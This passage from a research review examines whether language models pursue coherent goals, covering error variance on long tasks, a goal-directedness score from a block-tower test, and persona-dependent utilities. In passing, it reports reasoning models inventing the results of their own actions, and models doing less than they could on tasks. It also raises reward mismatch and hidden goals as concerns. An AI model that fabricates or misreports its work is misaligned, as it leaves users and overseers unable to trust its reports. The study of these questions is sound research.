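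Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure is weak support for this conclusion because it doesn't measure the coherence of goals. A burglar who tries a different window every night has high variance but a stable goal, and a calculator with a faulty key makes the same mistake every time without having any goal. The researchers also have to choose a target to measure bias against, such as the correct answer or a set of software tests, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can learn about hidden goals. They believe that their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what developers rewarded and what those developers wanted. Where there is such a mismatch, they expect it to become the main source of error as models improve.

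The finding about long tasks is still useful to engineers. If an agent works for hours and fails in a different way each time, they can't rely on testing to show how it will typically fail.

### Effort towards a given goal

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, a model that can't solve a problem and one that doesn't bother look alike. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. Rohin Shah, whose 2018 post began much of the dispute about coherence, is one of the authors. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

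goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model reaches 16.5 cm. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain it was capable of, or 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly but makes full use of the skill it has would still score 1. It would not score 1 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour.

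Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing it separately on each part of the task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it went ahead after one measurement and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects something stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make the models fully goal-directed.

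A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals, because the score reflects only how well it pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short, and a model that measures each block once could be pursuing brevity very well. The tests used only tasks with blocks and models from early 2025 or before. The team left out models trained to reason at length because these often invented the results of their own actions, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents that companies sell now.

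A later study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), changed the agent's surroundings while keeping the task equally hard. This method resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agents. The agent coped with the changes and with goals that were only steps towards another goal, but irrelevant objects that looked like goals could distract it. The study also examined the network's internal activity for information about the goal, so it combines a behavioural definition with a cognitive one.

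### Which agent the tests measure

Economists who test a shopper know whose choices they are recording, but this is less clear with a language model. The agent could be the trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the character the model plays, a single run, or a group of runs or models working together.

The same weights can produce characters with very different preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted separate utilities for a model's usual assistant character and six others, including an evil one, a slacker and a mathematician. No two sets correlated above 0.51. Mazeika and colleagues had found something similar when they asked a model to answer as various politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

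A language model can play both Sanders and Trump, and their disagreement would be an odd reason to call its weights incoherent. We could give the weights a single utility function by including the prompt in every outcome, but then any set of characters would fit, just as any journey fits a traveller who may care about the order of her stops. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role. By this standard, *Utility Engineering* mostly measured the default assistant, and the utilities it reports may not apply when a user asks the model to play another character.

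If Chawla and colleagues are right, a model may answer from a different ranking each time, even when it plays the same character. The average over a thousand answers may then match none of those rankings. Researchers could test this by asking a model to make many comparisons within one conversation, then repeating the test in another. If the answers within each conversation fit a single ranking, but the ranking differs between conversations, a single conversation is a better candidate for the agent than the character is. Researchers would have to account for the model matching its answers to earlier ones in the same conversation.

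The choice of unit also changes what error-incoherence means. The measure compares separate runs, so ten runs that each consistently pursued a different goal would appear highly incoherent. Combining runs can also give steadier answers than any single run. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several runs of o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions but is much harder when each run acts on the world, because actions such as deleting a file can't be averaged.

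Most of these experiments record short, separate answers, whereas an engineer who lets a model work on her files for a day relies on one long run, in one role, with whatever software carries out its commands. The experiments with software repairs and block towers are closer to her situation, but they too test one model working alone. If she uses a team of models, she would have to test the team as a whole, because three models with consistent preferences can still form a committee that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
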